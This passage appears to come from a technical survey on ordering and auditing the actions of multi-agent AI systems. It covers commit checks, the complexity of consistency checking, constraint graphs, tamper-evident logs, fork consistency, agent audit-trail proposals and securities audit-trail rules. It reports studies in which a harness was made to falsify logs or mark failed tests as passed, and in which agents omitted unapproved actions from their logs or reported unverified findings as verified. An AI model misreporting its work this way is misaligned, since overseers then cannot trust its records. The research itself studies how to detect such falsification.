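*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) widens the final check to cover information outside the database. Suppose an agent orders parts after checking the stock, the supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. The certificate file may be unchanged even though the issuer has revoked the certificate. Under the strict version of the paper's rule, the order can go through only if everything the agent relied on is still valid at the same moment and stays protected until the order is final.

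A looser version allows the order if it is acceptable under the current information, even if some of that information has changed. The prototype blocked every fault in 28 test histories and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. An agent whose order fails the check must still spend time reasoning again.

### Separate copies

Many coding systems give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the changes later. This way, agents don't see each other's half-finished edits, and git reports a conflict if two agents change the same lines.

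This catches only some of the problems that serializability rules out. A merge can succeed and still leave broken code, as with the renamed function. Lyu and colleagues add that a reviewer, human or model, often can't tell from the merged code why each agent made its changes. Some data types can merge automatically, but only if their operations give the same result in any order. And nobody can copy a production cluster and merge the copy back afterwards.

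| Approach | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A failed job has a compensating step for each completed one | Other agents act on steps that the system later reverses |
| Atomix | A transaction commits only if what it read is current, and irreversible actions wait for the commit | A later phase relies on something an earlier phase read |
| Separate copies with merging | Agents don't see each other's unfinished edits, and overlapping edits cause a conflict | Edits to different places contradict each other |

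### How large coding teams handle conflicts

Carlini's agents merged each other's changes into their own copies before sharing their work. They resolved the frequent merge conflicts themselves. This worked while there were many separate tests to fix. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini kept the sixteen agents from all fixing the same bug by dividing the work differently. A new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' own compiler, so each agent found different bugs. No locking or merging rule could have achieved this, because sixteen agents fixing the same bug one after another would still accomplish only as much as one agent.

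Cursor's agents also worked in separate copies, but there were many more of them. Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) that agents were bad at resolving their own merge conflicts and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor now gives each conflict to a separate agent with no stake in either change. It also splits up files that many agents edit and has planners record design decisions in shared documents.

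Cursor compared its old and new agent systems by having a team of agents in each rebuild the SQLite database from its manual, using the same model. The old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it in its second hour, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Cursor had changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most. The old team also wrote three separate packages for handling SQL, which no merge tool would report as a conflict.

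Cursor accepts a small, steady number of errors in the code its agents share, instead of trying to keep that code correct at every moment. Lin explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) that requiring every change to be free of errors had brought work to a near standstill, with many agents rushing to fix the same small mistake. The team suggested having an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release.

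That is reasonable for software, because developers can test and repair it before anyone uses it. Payments to suppliers and emails to customers take effect as soon as an agent sends them, so those actions need a hold like the ones in MTPO and Atomix, even if the rest of the team works without one.

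## Can an auditor tell from the logs whether one order existed?

Suppose several agents have finished their work and an auditor has a log from each. Each log lists one agent's reads and writes in program order, with their values, but does not show how they were ordered relative to the other agents' calls. To find out whether the run was sequentially consistent, the auditor has to try to merge the logs into a single list in which every read returns the latest value written before it.

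Gibbons and Korach (1992) posed this problem for multiprocessors in *The Complexity of Sequential Consistency*. They proved it NP-complete, as Cantin, Lipasti and Smith report in *The Complexity of Verifying Memory Coherence and Consistency*. Anyone can check a proposed order quickly by reading through it once. But no known algorithm can always find an order, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of calls. Such an algorithm would also solve every other NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

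Trying every order takes far too long. Three logs of ten calls each can be merged in about 5.6 trillion ways.

### Why the search is hard

The difficulty comes from pairs of writes whose order the logs don't show. Suppose agent 1 sets a thermostat to "day" and agent 2 sets it to "night". Agent 3 posts a message on a board after reading "day" and then "night". Agent 4 posts one after reading "night" and then "day". Until somebody sets the thermostat again, only agent 3 can have posted if "day" was written first, and only agent 4 if "night" was. The order of the two writes therefore works like a choice between true and false.

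Now suppose there are 50 thermostats and 100 boards. Another agent's log shows that it found a message on every board before anyone changed a thermostat again. The messages are identical, and any of three agents could have posted on each board. The auditor has to choose an order for each thermostat's pair of writes so that every board gets at least one message, but a choice that fills one board may leave another empty. The 50 pairs can be ordered in more than a quadrillion combinations. Deciding whether any of them fills every board is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem, and Cantin and colleagues use much the same construction in their proofs.

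Knowing who posted each message does not help the auditor enough. *Verifying PRAM Consistency over Read/Write Traces of Data Replicas* (Wei, De Biasi and colleagues, 2013) cites another result by Gibbons and Korach, that checking whether one order existed remains NP-complete when the auditor knows which write each read saw. It also remains NP-complete when the auditor knows the order of writes to each item but not which write each read saw.

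Checking each item separately does not solve the problem either. Cantin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single order exists for the whole log is still NP-complete when every item's record has a valid order on its own. Each item may have many valid orders, and perhaps only one combination of them can be merged into a single order.

These results concern the worst case. Real agents are unlikely to produce logs like the thermostat puzzle, so a search program may often find an order quickly. But the auditor cannot count on an answer by a deadline, especially if no order exists and the program has to rule out every possible order.

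### Restrictions that help

Researchers have looked for kinds of logs that are always easier to check. In the table, a switch means moving to another agent's log before finishing the current one.

| Restriction on the logs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Three agents, any number of items | NP-complete |
| Two items, any number of agents | NP-complete |
| Fixed numbers of agents and items | Polynomial |
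| One writer per item | NP-complete |
| One writer per item, fixed number of agents | Polynomial |
| One writer per item, fixed number of switches | Polynomial |
| Two writers per item, no switches | NP-complete |

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be very slow. *Stateless Model Checking under a Reads-Value-From Equivalence* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ × kᵈ⁺¹ steps at worst for n calls, k agents and d items. For 1,000 calls by four agents on five items, that is about 4 × 10¹⁸ steps, and adding a fifth agent would multiply the figure by nearly 4,000.

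The results on switches come from *Verifying Sequential Consistency under Bounded Preemptions* (Govind, Krishna and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithm tries every choice of switching points, which cut the logs into blocks that run without interruption. Suppose an agent's last block reads a price of 20, and the only agent that sets the price ends its last block by setting it to 25. The reading block must come before the writing block, because nobody could change the price back to 20 afterwards. If a second agent could also set the price, it might change it back to 20 before the read, so the algorithm couldn't infer the order this way.

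An order with no switches runs each agent's whole log in turn. If each log covers one task, checking for such an order means checking whether the results match some serial order of the tasks. Checking bare logs for that stronger guarantee is therefore NP-complete too, even if no item has more than two writers.

Govind and colleagues chose this restriction because many bugs in ordinary programs appear after only a few switches. An auditor can use it to look first for a valid order with few switches. If that search fails, a valid order with more switches may still exist. For example, two agents that take turns sending each other twenty messages need dozens of switches.

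The pattern of sharing can also make the check easier. In a graph of the agents, a line joins two agents if they use the same item and at least one of them writes to it. If the lines form no loop and the auditor knows which write each read got its value from, the check is efficient for any number of agents, as Mathur, Pavlogiannis and Viswanathan (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Dynamic Data Race Prediction*. The lines form no loop when a coordinator exchanges files separately with each worker, but they do if two of those workers also edit a file together.

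A weaker guarantee is not always easier to audit. In *How Hard is Weak-Memory Testing?*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2024) prove that checking several forms of causal consistency is NP-complete even with fixed numbers of agents, items and values. Sequential consistency can be checked in polynomial time under those limits. When each item has only one writer, a weaker guarantee can be easier to check than sequential consistency. In *Complexity of Consistency Testing for the Release-Acquire Semantics*, Govind, Krishna and colleagues (2026) check release-acquire consistency, a weaker guarantee from the C programming language, in about n³ steps for any number of agents.

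### Looking for a cycle

The check becomes easy for any number of agents and items if the logs show which write produced the value each read returned and the order of writes to each item. Version numbers provide both if the service gives each write to an item the next number and logs the version number with each read.

The auditor can then draw a constraint graph. It resembles the precedence graph used to test for serializability, but has a point for each operation instead of each task. The arrows run

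- from each operation to the same agent's next operation;
- from each write to the next write to the same item;
- from each write to every read that returned its version;
- from each read to the write that replaced the version it returned.

If the arrows form no cycle, some order of the operations follows them all. In that order, each read comes after the write whose value it returned and before the next write to that item, so the order is valid. If there is a cycle, no valid order keeps the recorded order of writes. Qadeer proves both directions in *Verifying Sequential Consistency on Shared-Memory Multiprocessors by Model Checking*. According to Cantin and colleagues, the check takes on the order of n log n steps for n calls, or about 20 million for a million calls.

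Here is a small example with three agents, a price and a shop banner:

| Agent | Operation | Version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sets the price to 18 | Price 2 |
| A | Posts the banner "Sale" | Banner 1 |
| B | Sets the price to 20 | Price 1 |
| C | Reads the banner and gets "Sale" | Banner 1 |
| C | Reads the price and gets 20 | Price 1 |

A changed the price to version 2 before posting the banner. C read the banner after A posted it, then read the price. C got version 1, so it must have read the price before A changed it. These four arrows form a cycle from A's price change back to itself.

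If A's price had been version 1 and B's had been version 2, there would be no cycle. A could have set the price and posted the banner, then B set the price to 20, and then C read both.

Lamport's definition does not require the order to match the service's version numbers, so the test can find a cycle in results that are sequentially consistent. The results in the table are an example, because they fit an order in which 18 came before 20. As Cantin and colleagues warn, a cycle may mean only that the auditor started with the wrong order of writes. But if the version numbers match the order in which the service applied the writes, the cycle shows that C got an outdated price. For most audits, knowing this is more useful than knowing whether some other order would fit.

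Without version numbers, an auditor can still work out part of the order. Roy, Zeisset and colleagues, in *Fast and Generalized Polynomial Time Memory Consistency Verification*, describe how Intel does this when testing processors. The tests write a different value each time, so each read reveals which write it saw. The program then adds arrows by two rules:

- If another write to the item must come before a read, it must also come before the write that the read saw.
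- If the write that a read saw must come before another write to the item, the read must come before that other write too.

It repeats this until it finds no new arrows, then looks for a cycle. In the price example, the rules put 18 before 20 because C read the price after A had changed it and still got 20.

Any cycle found this way proves a violation, but the method can miss violations because it may leave some pairs of writes unordered. Roy and colleagues consider the missed cases insignificant for testing processors. Chip testers can also run more random tests, while an auditor investigating an incident has only one set of logs.

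### What the log should record

The constraint graph determines most of the fields a log needs:

| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Agent's name and a running number for its calls | Program order |
| Item that the call read or changed | Which operations to compare |
| Version that a write created | Order of writes to the item |
| Version that a read returned | Which write the read saw and which write replaced it |
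| Starting version of each item | Whether a read returned the starting value or the result of an unlogged write |
| Whether a failed or cancelled call took effect | Whether the call belongs in the graph |

A call that reads and writes in one step needs both version fields. The graph does not use the values, but the log should include them so the auditor can detect a service that returned the wrong content under the right version number.

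Khan's log format also marks cancelled operations and lists, for each operation, the earlier operations whose writes it observed. Without these two fields, an auditor cannot be sure whether an agent's surviving work relied on something the system later cancelled. Khan's fallback is to flag every read of a value that no surviving logged write produced. This catches genuine cases, but also flags harmless reads of starting values unless the log records those values as writes.

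An agent cannot work out version numbers by itself, so the service or a gateway has to provide them unless the item has only one writer. In that case, the writes must follow that agent's program order, so the auditor already knows their order. Wei and colleagues mention that a write can carry a unique label made from the writer's name and a running count. If reads return the label along with the value, the auditor can draw the whole graph without help from the service. In this case a cycle also proves that the run was not sequentially consistent, because no other order of writes is possible.

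The graph covers only what the logs contain, so it can omit a value that an agent reused from its context. It is also reliable only if nobody has altered the logs.

### A valid order may not be the true one

A valid order shows only what could have happened, and as Qadeer points out, it can differ greatly from the order in which events happened. This matters when the auditor wants to know who was at fault.

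Suppose agent 1 sets a department's spending limit to 500, and agent 2 sets it to 900. Agent 3 reads the limit, gets 900, and pays a bill of 800 through a separate payment service. Three orders fit the agents' logs:

| Order | Apparent fault if the limit should have been 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 sets 500, 2 sets 900, 3 reads 900, 3 pays 800 | Agent 2 raised the limit |
| 2 sets 900, 3 reads 900, 3 pays 800, 1 sets 500 | Agent 1 lowered the limit too late |
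| 2 sets 900, 3 reads 900, 1 sets 500, 3 pays 800 | Agent 3 paid without checking the limit again |

Agent 1's write can go anywhere except between agent 2's write and agent 3's read, because agent 3 would then have read 500. An auditor who accepts the first valid order a search program finds could blame any of the three agents.

Version numbers narrow down the possible orders. If 500 was version 1 of the limit and 900 was version 2, only the order at the top of the table remains. If 900 was version 1, agent 1 must have lowered the limit after agent 3 read it. But the auditor cannot tell whether this happened before or after the payment, because the payment service numbers its records separately.

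### What timestamps add

Timestamps can order events at different services, provided the auditor knows how far wrong each clock might be. If a clock reads t and its error is at most e, the true time was between t − e and t + e. Event a therefore came before event b if

- tₐ + eₐ < t_b − e_b.

Suppose the limit service recorded the change to 500 at 14:03:10, and the payment service recorded the payment at 14:03:12. If each clock is accurate to within half a second, the change happened by 14:03:10.5 and the payment no earlier than 14:03:11.5, so Agent 3 paid after the limit had fallen. If each clock could be wrong by two seconds, the ranges overlap and either event could have come first. The auditor should then report both possibilities.

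These times must show when each change took effect. An agent's own log usually shows only when a call started and when the reply arrived, and the change could have happened at any point in between. If the payment call took 40 seconds, the auditor can only place the change somewhere within those 40 seconds, even with a perfect clock. The auditor can be sure that one call took effect before another only if the first call's latest possible end comes before the second call's earliest possible start.

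The auditor can add an arrow to the constraint graph for every pair of events whose order is clear from the clocks, then look for cycles again. If there are none, at least one order fits the results, the version numbers and the clocks. If the new arrows create a cycle, a service may have returned an outdated value even though the run was sequentially consistent. A clock may also have been off by more than its stated error, so the auditor should check the clocks before concluding that the service was at fault.

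Timestamps do not replace version numbers. Wei and colleagues note that checking linearizability, which uses the real-time order of calls, is also NP-complete in general. Timestamps are enough by themselves only when they order every pair of conflicting operations, and they may not order some pairs when agents write to the same item within a fraction of a second.

In the spending-limit example, the company could avoid relying on clocks by keeping the limit and the payments in one service that numbers all changes in a single sequence. An auditor could then tell from the numbers whether the limit was lowered before the payment.

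## What does an agreed log of actions show, and what does it leave out?

If a gateway numbers every call as it happens, an investigator doesn't have to work out the order from separate logs. The investigator can rely on that order only if nobody has altered the log and everyone else holds the same version. Even then, the log may leave out facts the investigator needs, such as whether an agent received the message it is accused of ignoring.

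### Hash chains

The usual protection against later changes is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. In the audit log of *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

- hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n).

If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. Deleting an entry or swapping two also breaks the chain, so the chain protects the order as well as the contents. A checker recomputes the hashes from the start and reports the first mismatch. The operator can still erase private material later, because the hashes cover only a digest of it.

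Anyone who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 5 and recomputing every later hash. They can also cut off the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To catch either change, someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

Chen and colleagues, who tested ways of deciding which agent gets through a doorway, also tested their simulator's journal. They did 12 runs with scripted agents, totaling 144 steps. The journal records the starting state and the changes at each step, linked by a hash chain. A separate program rebuilt the simulated world from the journal alone, without calling a language model, and the result matched all 156 saved checkpoints.

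Chen and colleagues then made 1,332 corrupted journals by deleting, duplicating, swapping or changing records, or by cutting off the end. The checker rejected all 1,332 when it had a separately kept copy of the final state. Without that copy, it accepted all 144 journals that stopped early after a complete step. In 12 more tests, they changed some metadata and recomputed the hashes. All 12 journals passed the internal checks but failed when compared with the original hashes. They conclude that replay verifies "consistency, not authenticity".

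The replay used the agents' recorded decisions, so it shows that those decisions lead to the recorded state. It can't show why a model made them. The journal also leaves out the model's internal state and random numbers, so nobody could use it to rerun a model's decision under the same conditions.

### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain protects a log entry only after the entry has been written. For most agents, the harness (the software that passes messages between the model and its tools) writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, then made aider keep false records. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

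Gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model requests several, SWE-agent rejects the request and prompts it to send just one, but logs neither the request nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 logs were missing calls that SWE-agent had rejected for this or a similar reason. Numbering the entries would not have revealed the gaps, because SWE-agent would have numbered only the entries it wrote.

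Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they kept a second log, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model and every process the harness started. A program then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the logs. With its rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Readers who had only the harness's record did much worse. On another set of runs, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

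The second log has to cover actions as well as messages. When Dai and colleagues made a harness report a failed test to the model as passed, the log of messages recorded the same false result. The log of processes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where this happened. The method assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest, although in one set of runs the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched that log exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

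Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing an agent's log cannot make up for the lack of a second party recording the agent's actions. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every attachment its agent emailed to outsiders in March. If the agent sends an unapproved attachment and leaves it out of its log, the log is the same as if the email had never been sent, so no check of that log alone can confirm the claim. Refuting the claim is easier, because one unapproved email is enough if the record of approvals is complete. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded a fourth.

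### Different orders for different observers

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log. Suppose agents from two companies claim the same contract through a log that a third company runs. The operator shows each company a version in which its own agent's claim came first, and both versions have valid hash chains.

Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, built a file system that limits this kind of deception. In its simplest version, a participant does the following for every operation:

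1. It downloads the full history and checks the others' signatures.
2. It checks that the history contains its own previous operation.
3. It adds the new operation, signs the whole extended history and sends it back.

With this design, the operator can't show the two claims in opposite orders. Agent 2's signature on claim 2 covers everything agent 2 had seen by then. If that did not include claim 1, the first company can tell that claim 2 doesn't belong after it. The operator can only hide each claim from the other company, and must then hide everything that follows, because agent 1's next signature also covers claim 1. The second company would discover the deception as soon as it saw anything else from agent 1.

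Li and colleagues call this guarantee fork consistency. Li (2006), in *Building Trustworthy Storage Services out of Untrusted Infrastructure*, defines it by three conditions on honest participants:

- every participant's history is part of one valid list of all operations, in the same order;
- every participant sees all of its own earlier operations;
- any two histories that contain the same operation are identical up to that operation.

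This makes the server easy to audit. If all participants have seen one another's latest operations, they have all seen the same history, and the server has not deceived anyone up to that point. In *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, Mazières, Li and Shasha describe this as magnifying subtle failures into obvious ones. A server that hides a single change splits the participants into two groups and must hide each group's later operations from the other, which people who talk to each other will soon notice.

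The full system replaces the histories with signed version numbers. After a split, A's record might list A at version 2 and B at version 1, while B's record lists A at version 1 and B at version 2. Each record is behind the other on one version number, which can't happen if the server is honest.

The server can still hide one agent's work from another without being detected. If agent A changes a file and shuts down, the server can discard the change before agent B starts, and B cannot tell that A was ever there. This is a serious gap for agents that stop after one task. Li and colleagues suggest adding a trusted machine that updates a single file through the server every five seconds. If participants can all see its latest update, they shared the same history at most five seconds ago.

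*Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (2015), a survey, describes a version of the guarantee called fork sequential consistency. Participants who see the same operation must share one history of everything before it, but that history need not follow the order in which operations happened in real time. *Fork Sequential Consistency is Blocking* (2008) proves that participants may still have to wait for each other, even when the server is honest. Researchers had hoped that dropping the real-time requirement would prevent this. An agent that stops partway through an operation could therefore hold up the others.

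### Witnesses who compare log heads

Agents from different companies may never contact each other, so a third party has to compare their versions of the log. A Merkle tree makes this comparison quick. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. It signs that hash together with the number of entries to produce the log's head. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included. The operator can also give a short proof that the log under a newer head only adds entries to the log under an older one.

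Certificate Transparency keeps logs like this of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, so a site's owner can look for certificates issued to impostors. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same design to agents' actions, says that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates.

*Right to History* also treats the proof that links two heads as a guarantee that the log has not split. This holds only if someone compares heads from different observers, because an operator with two versions of the log can prove to each audience that the version it sees has only grown. If two observers compare their signed heads and find the same number of entries but different hashes, they have proof that the operator kept two versions.

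Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness signs a head only after checking that it extends the last head the witness signed, and users reject any head with too few witness signatures. If at most one of four witnesses is dishonest, users can require three signatures. Two conflicting heads then can't both get three, for the same reason that four servers running a Byzantine protocol can't confirm two orders.

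Witnesses have less to do than those servers, because they neither choose the order nor carry out the calls. Like the servers, they don't prevent false entries or favouritism in the order.

### The revoked approval

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Corrected Memory* that a log may not show whether an agent did its duty, even when nobody has altered the log and everyone has the same copy. In their main example, an agent that receives a revocation must cancel the affected order by a deadline. A manager revokes the approval for a purchase, and a procurement agent then places the order.

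The log may show beyond doubt that the revocation came before the order. It does not follow that the agent had received the revocation by then, or ever did. If it did receive it, there are three possible verdicts:

- The agent complied, if it cancelled the order in time and the cancellation remained in force.
- The agent violated the rule, if the records cover every way of cancelling and contain no valid cancellation.
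- Nobody can tell, if the agent might have cancelled through a channel that the log doesn't cover.

Zhao and Yu and colleagues rely on the same argument. If a compliant run and a violating run leave identical records, any fixed method of judging those records must be wrong about one of the runs, even with a better auditor or a more capable model.

To find out which evidence matters, Yu and colleagues assembled 450 pairs of runs from three multi-agent benchmarks. Human annotators agreed that in 398 of the pairs, one run complied with a rule and the other broke it. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence from both runs in a pair, kept the events in order, checked whether the two records had become identical, and put the evidence back.

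| Evidence removed | Pairs that became identical | Pairs that differed again once it was restored |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent received the information | 69 of 80 | 69 of 69 |
| What information an action depended on | 65 of 79 | 63 of 65 |
| Whether the agent had authority to act | 68 of 81 | 65 of 68 |
| Whether an older version was still allowed | 57 of 76 | 55 of 57 |
| Whether a repair still held at the deadline | 69 of 82 | 69 of 69 |
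| Total | 328 of 398 (82.4%) | 321 of 328 (97.9%) |

Only four pairs were identical before anything was removed. In one pair, each agent applied the same patch to its website's encryption settings, but someone later reversed one of the patches. Because the records were cut off at the patch, nobody could tell from them which site was still secure.

The experiment shows that a log can preserve the order of events and still be useless for deciding whether an agent followed a rule. Yu and colleagues chose which evidence to delete, so the 82.4% does not estimate how often real logs fail this way. The 97.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because the restored evidence in the website example was a field stating whether the repair was still active at the deadline, which is very close to the verdict itself.

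### What went wrong in unmodified logs

Yu and colleagues also had annotators read 360 unmodified logs. The annotators found violations in 43 and could not reach a verdict on 29 others. In 29 of the 43 logs with violations, an agent had relied on something its evidence didn't support, for example by promising a shipment after the stock lookup had failed. In eight, an agent had overstated a weak finding, for example by reporting "unverified" information as verified.

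None of the 43 failures was mainly a case of an agent acting on a replaced value, ignoring information that another agent had given it, or overwriting another agent's work with a conflicting entry. Khan's search of the MAST records for stale values also found none. A perfect common order or delivery receipts would therefore have done little to explain these failures. An investigator would need to compare each claim with the evidence behind it.

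These logs are not a representative sample, though. Of the 43 violations, 38 came from a collection that contains only failed tasks. The logs also come from research systems, where agents may share less data than they would in a company's live database.

### Received, read and acted on

A message passes through several steps before it reaches a language model. A mail server may deliver the revocation to the harness, which may then drop it when shortening the agent's context, before the model runs again. The delivery receipt would be accurate, but the model would have chosen its next action without seeing the message.

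The best evidence of what input a model received is a copy of the request the harness sent to it. Dai and colleagues store these copies in their second log. An investigator can find the last request before the purchase and check whether it contains the revocation.

That still does not show whether the revocation affected the decision. A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence, because the model may mention a message it ignored or leave out one that mattered. A better test is to run the model several times each with and without the message and compare its choices. Khan did something similar with old and current values. The test requires the saved request and access to the same model, and it shows only how the model tends to behave.

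Recording these links while the agents work is safer than working them out afterwards, which is unreliable. Yu and colleagues built a program, CAVERT, that uses language models to infer the links from a log and then applies fixed rules. It reached the right verdict in 83.3% of 432 test runs. When the researchers supplied the correct links, the same rules were right in 97.9%. In a test with much of the evidence removed, 76 runs no longer had enough for a verdict, but CAVERT still reported "no violation" in 25 of them.

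### Proposals for agent audit trails

Several proposals from 2026 do record them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats the sequence of actions as the unit of harm. It records in linked order what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom it consulted and where a command ran, and stores a fingerprint of the record on a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) does the same for selected records, on the grounds that a log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. It keeps sensitive contents off the chain. The blockchain has the same role as Chen and colleagues' separately kept final state. It exposes later changes to the record, but it can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

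*AUDITA* (2026) concentrates on causes. Each message carries the hashes of the earlier messages it depends on, and the recipient signs for its delivery. The system also records when an agent had a duty to send a message and didn't. From these records it calculates a minimum level of involvement in a bad outcome for each party. This minimum holds under every reading of the evidence. But senders choose which earlier messages to cite, so the citations may be incomplete.

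A memory service can supply some of these links automatically. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, which records each item's writer and what the item was derived from. They traced back all 50 four-step chains in the test and found the correct writer recorded at every step. An investigator could use such records to find where a wrong figure entered the system, but not to tell whether the agent that retrieved the figure relied on it.

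In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that carries out an agent's call signs the receipt, so the evidence of what the agent did doesn't come only from the agent. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log, and witnesses also sign the log's heads. The design does not yet deal with suppressed receipts or a service that colludes with the agent.

Receipts are also of little use if they are optional. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) presents a checker for messages between companies and tests it on 1,600 cases with missing or faulty evidence. The checker accepted 100 of them, all missing a receipt that the policy had not required.

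The fields a log omits can matter as much as its cryptography. Zhao points out that AIMS, a draft on agent identity from an internet standards group, requires tamper-evident records but does not include an action's arguments in its seven minimum fields. A log that met the minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not to whom.

### How much a single order adds

The case for one complete order is strongest when agents compete. If two agents bid for the same item without knowing about each other, no message or receipt connects their bids, and only the seller's log can show which came first. Replaying the actions also requires the order of writes to each item.

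For most other questions, receipts and recorded causes are more useful to an investigator than the order of entries. Most neighbouring entries in a busy log are unrelated, and an investigator can easily mistake sequence for cause. In another of Zhao's examples, a user clicks "confirm" in an agent's chat window, and the agent then emails a document to a press address. The server that issues approvals has none for that recipient and document, so the company can't show that anyone approved the email, even though the order of entries suggests that the user did.

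Causal records also recover much of the order of events. If each service numbers the changes to its own data, and receipts connect one service to the next, Lamport's "happened before" relation puts every recorded cause before its effects. Two events stay unordered only if no recorded chain connects them.

That matters when a rule depends on timing alone. In the earlier spending-limit example, the company may forbid large payments from the moment the limit falls, whether or not the paying agent has heard about it. If no message passed between the two services, the investigator can't tell from receipts whether the payment or the limit change came first, and still needs a common sequence or accurate clocks.

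## Do any rules already require a common order of automated actions?

US securities rules come closest to requiring a common sequence. They require exchanges and brokers, whose computers trade on the same markets, to synchronise their clocks and report what happens to every buy or sell order to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The system is meant to put the events in each order's history in sequence, but it often can't establish which of two events in unrelated orders came first.

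### Why the SEC wanted one record

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. For decades, brokers answered its questions about trades on paper forms known as "blue sheets", according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). An electronic version came in the late 1980s, but it covers only completed trades. This makes it hard to investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they trade.

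Later systems also recorded orders, but each covered only part of the market. One began with Nasdaq shares after a 1996 settlement, and another covered options from 2000. Combining their records was slow and prone to error, partly because the records did not always share the fields needed to match them.

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The crash led the SEC to conclude that its data systems were outdated, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a common audit trail. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported in July 2024 that the system was complete.

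### How the system follows an order

Firms report when they create or receive an order, send it to another firm, change it, cancel it or carry it out. When one firm sends an order to another, both report it.

Each firm gives an order its own number, so the system has to link these numbers. If a broker numbers an order 17 and sends it to an exchange that numbers it 90, the reports of that transfer link the two numbers. The system gives the whole chain a single identifier, so an investigator can follow the order from the customer to the final trade, even if it passed through several firms.

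Firms must report to the audit trail by 8 a.m. on the day after the trading day and can send corrections until 8 a.m. on the third day. Regulators get the corrected and linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth. The audit trail therefore helps with investigations but can't stop a harmful trade. It also doesn't affect which order an exchange handles first.

### When links and timestamps run out

Slides from the CAT NMS Plan (2020), the agreement under which the exchanges run the system, explain that it needs these links because clocks drift, so an accurate sequence "cannot be based solely on the time stamps". The plan requires a correct sequence for the events of a particular order, from its receipt to its cancellation or execution.

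Links between parent and child events provide much of that sequence. A broker must receive an order before sending part of it to an exchange, so the receipt came first, whatever the clocks show. But two events can have the same parent. In one of the slides' examples, a broker changes an order twice, and both changes have the same order number and timestamp. One change sets the quantity to 300 shares and the other to 400, and the record doesn't show which quantity the customer ended up asking for.

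The slides consider using prices and quantities, which can sometimes match a change to the message that passed it on to another firm. This doesn't work if the change left that price or quantity the same, and it doesn't show which change came first. The slides therefore suggest that brokers add a sequence number whenever they can't guarantee unique timestamps within an order. Private trading venues already had a field for one.

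Version numbers serve the same purpose in agents' logs. But the broker's number would sequence only the events in the broker's own record of one order, and would not connect that order to anyone else's.

### How accurate the clocks must be

To tell which of two unrelated orders at different firms came first, an investigator has to rely mainly on the firms' clocks. The CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* gives the permitted errors from the time kept by the US standards institute NIST. Exchanges' clocks must be accurate to within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds) and brokers' clocks to within 50 milliseconds. Clocks used only for events that people handle manually may be off by up to a second.

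The original proposal allowed exchanges 50 milliseconds too. In April 2016, SEC commissioner Kara Stein objected that this would let regulators sequence only 8% of unrelated equity trades, Markets Media reported. The SEC tightened the limit for exchanges when it approved the plan, so that regulators could better sequence events across exchanges. The 8% figure therefore doesn't describe the current system, but brokers still have the 50-millisecond limit.

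Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock Sync Mandate* describes the draft technical standard, as of 2016, for MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. European regulators instead based the limit on how quickly a firm's messages could reach a trading venue. If they took a millisecond or less, the firm's clocks would have had to be accurate to within 100 microseconds, and otherwise to within a millisecond. The 100-microsecond limit is the same as the US limit for exchanges and 500 times stricter than the US limit for brokers.

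As with agents' logs, timestamps prove which event came first only if they differ by more than the two clocks' permitted errors added together:

| Where the two events were recorded | Timestamps must differ by more than |
|---|---|
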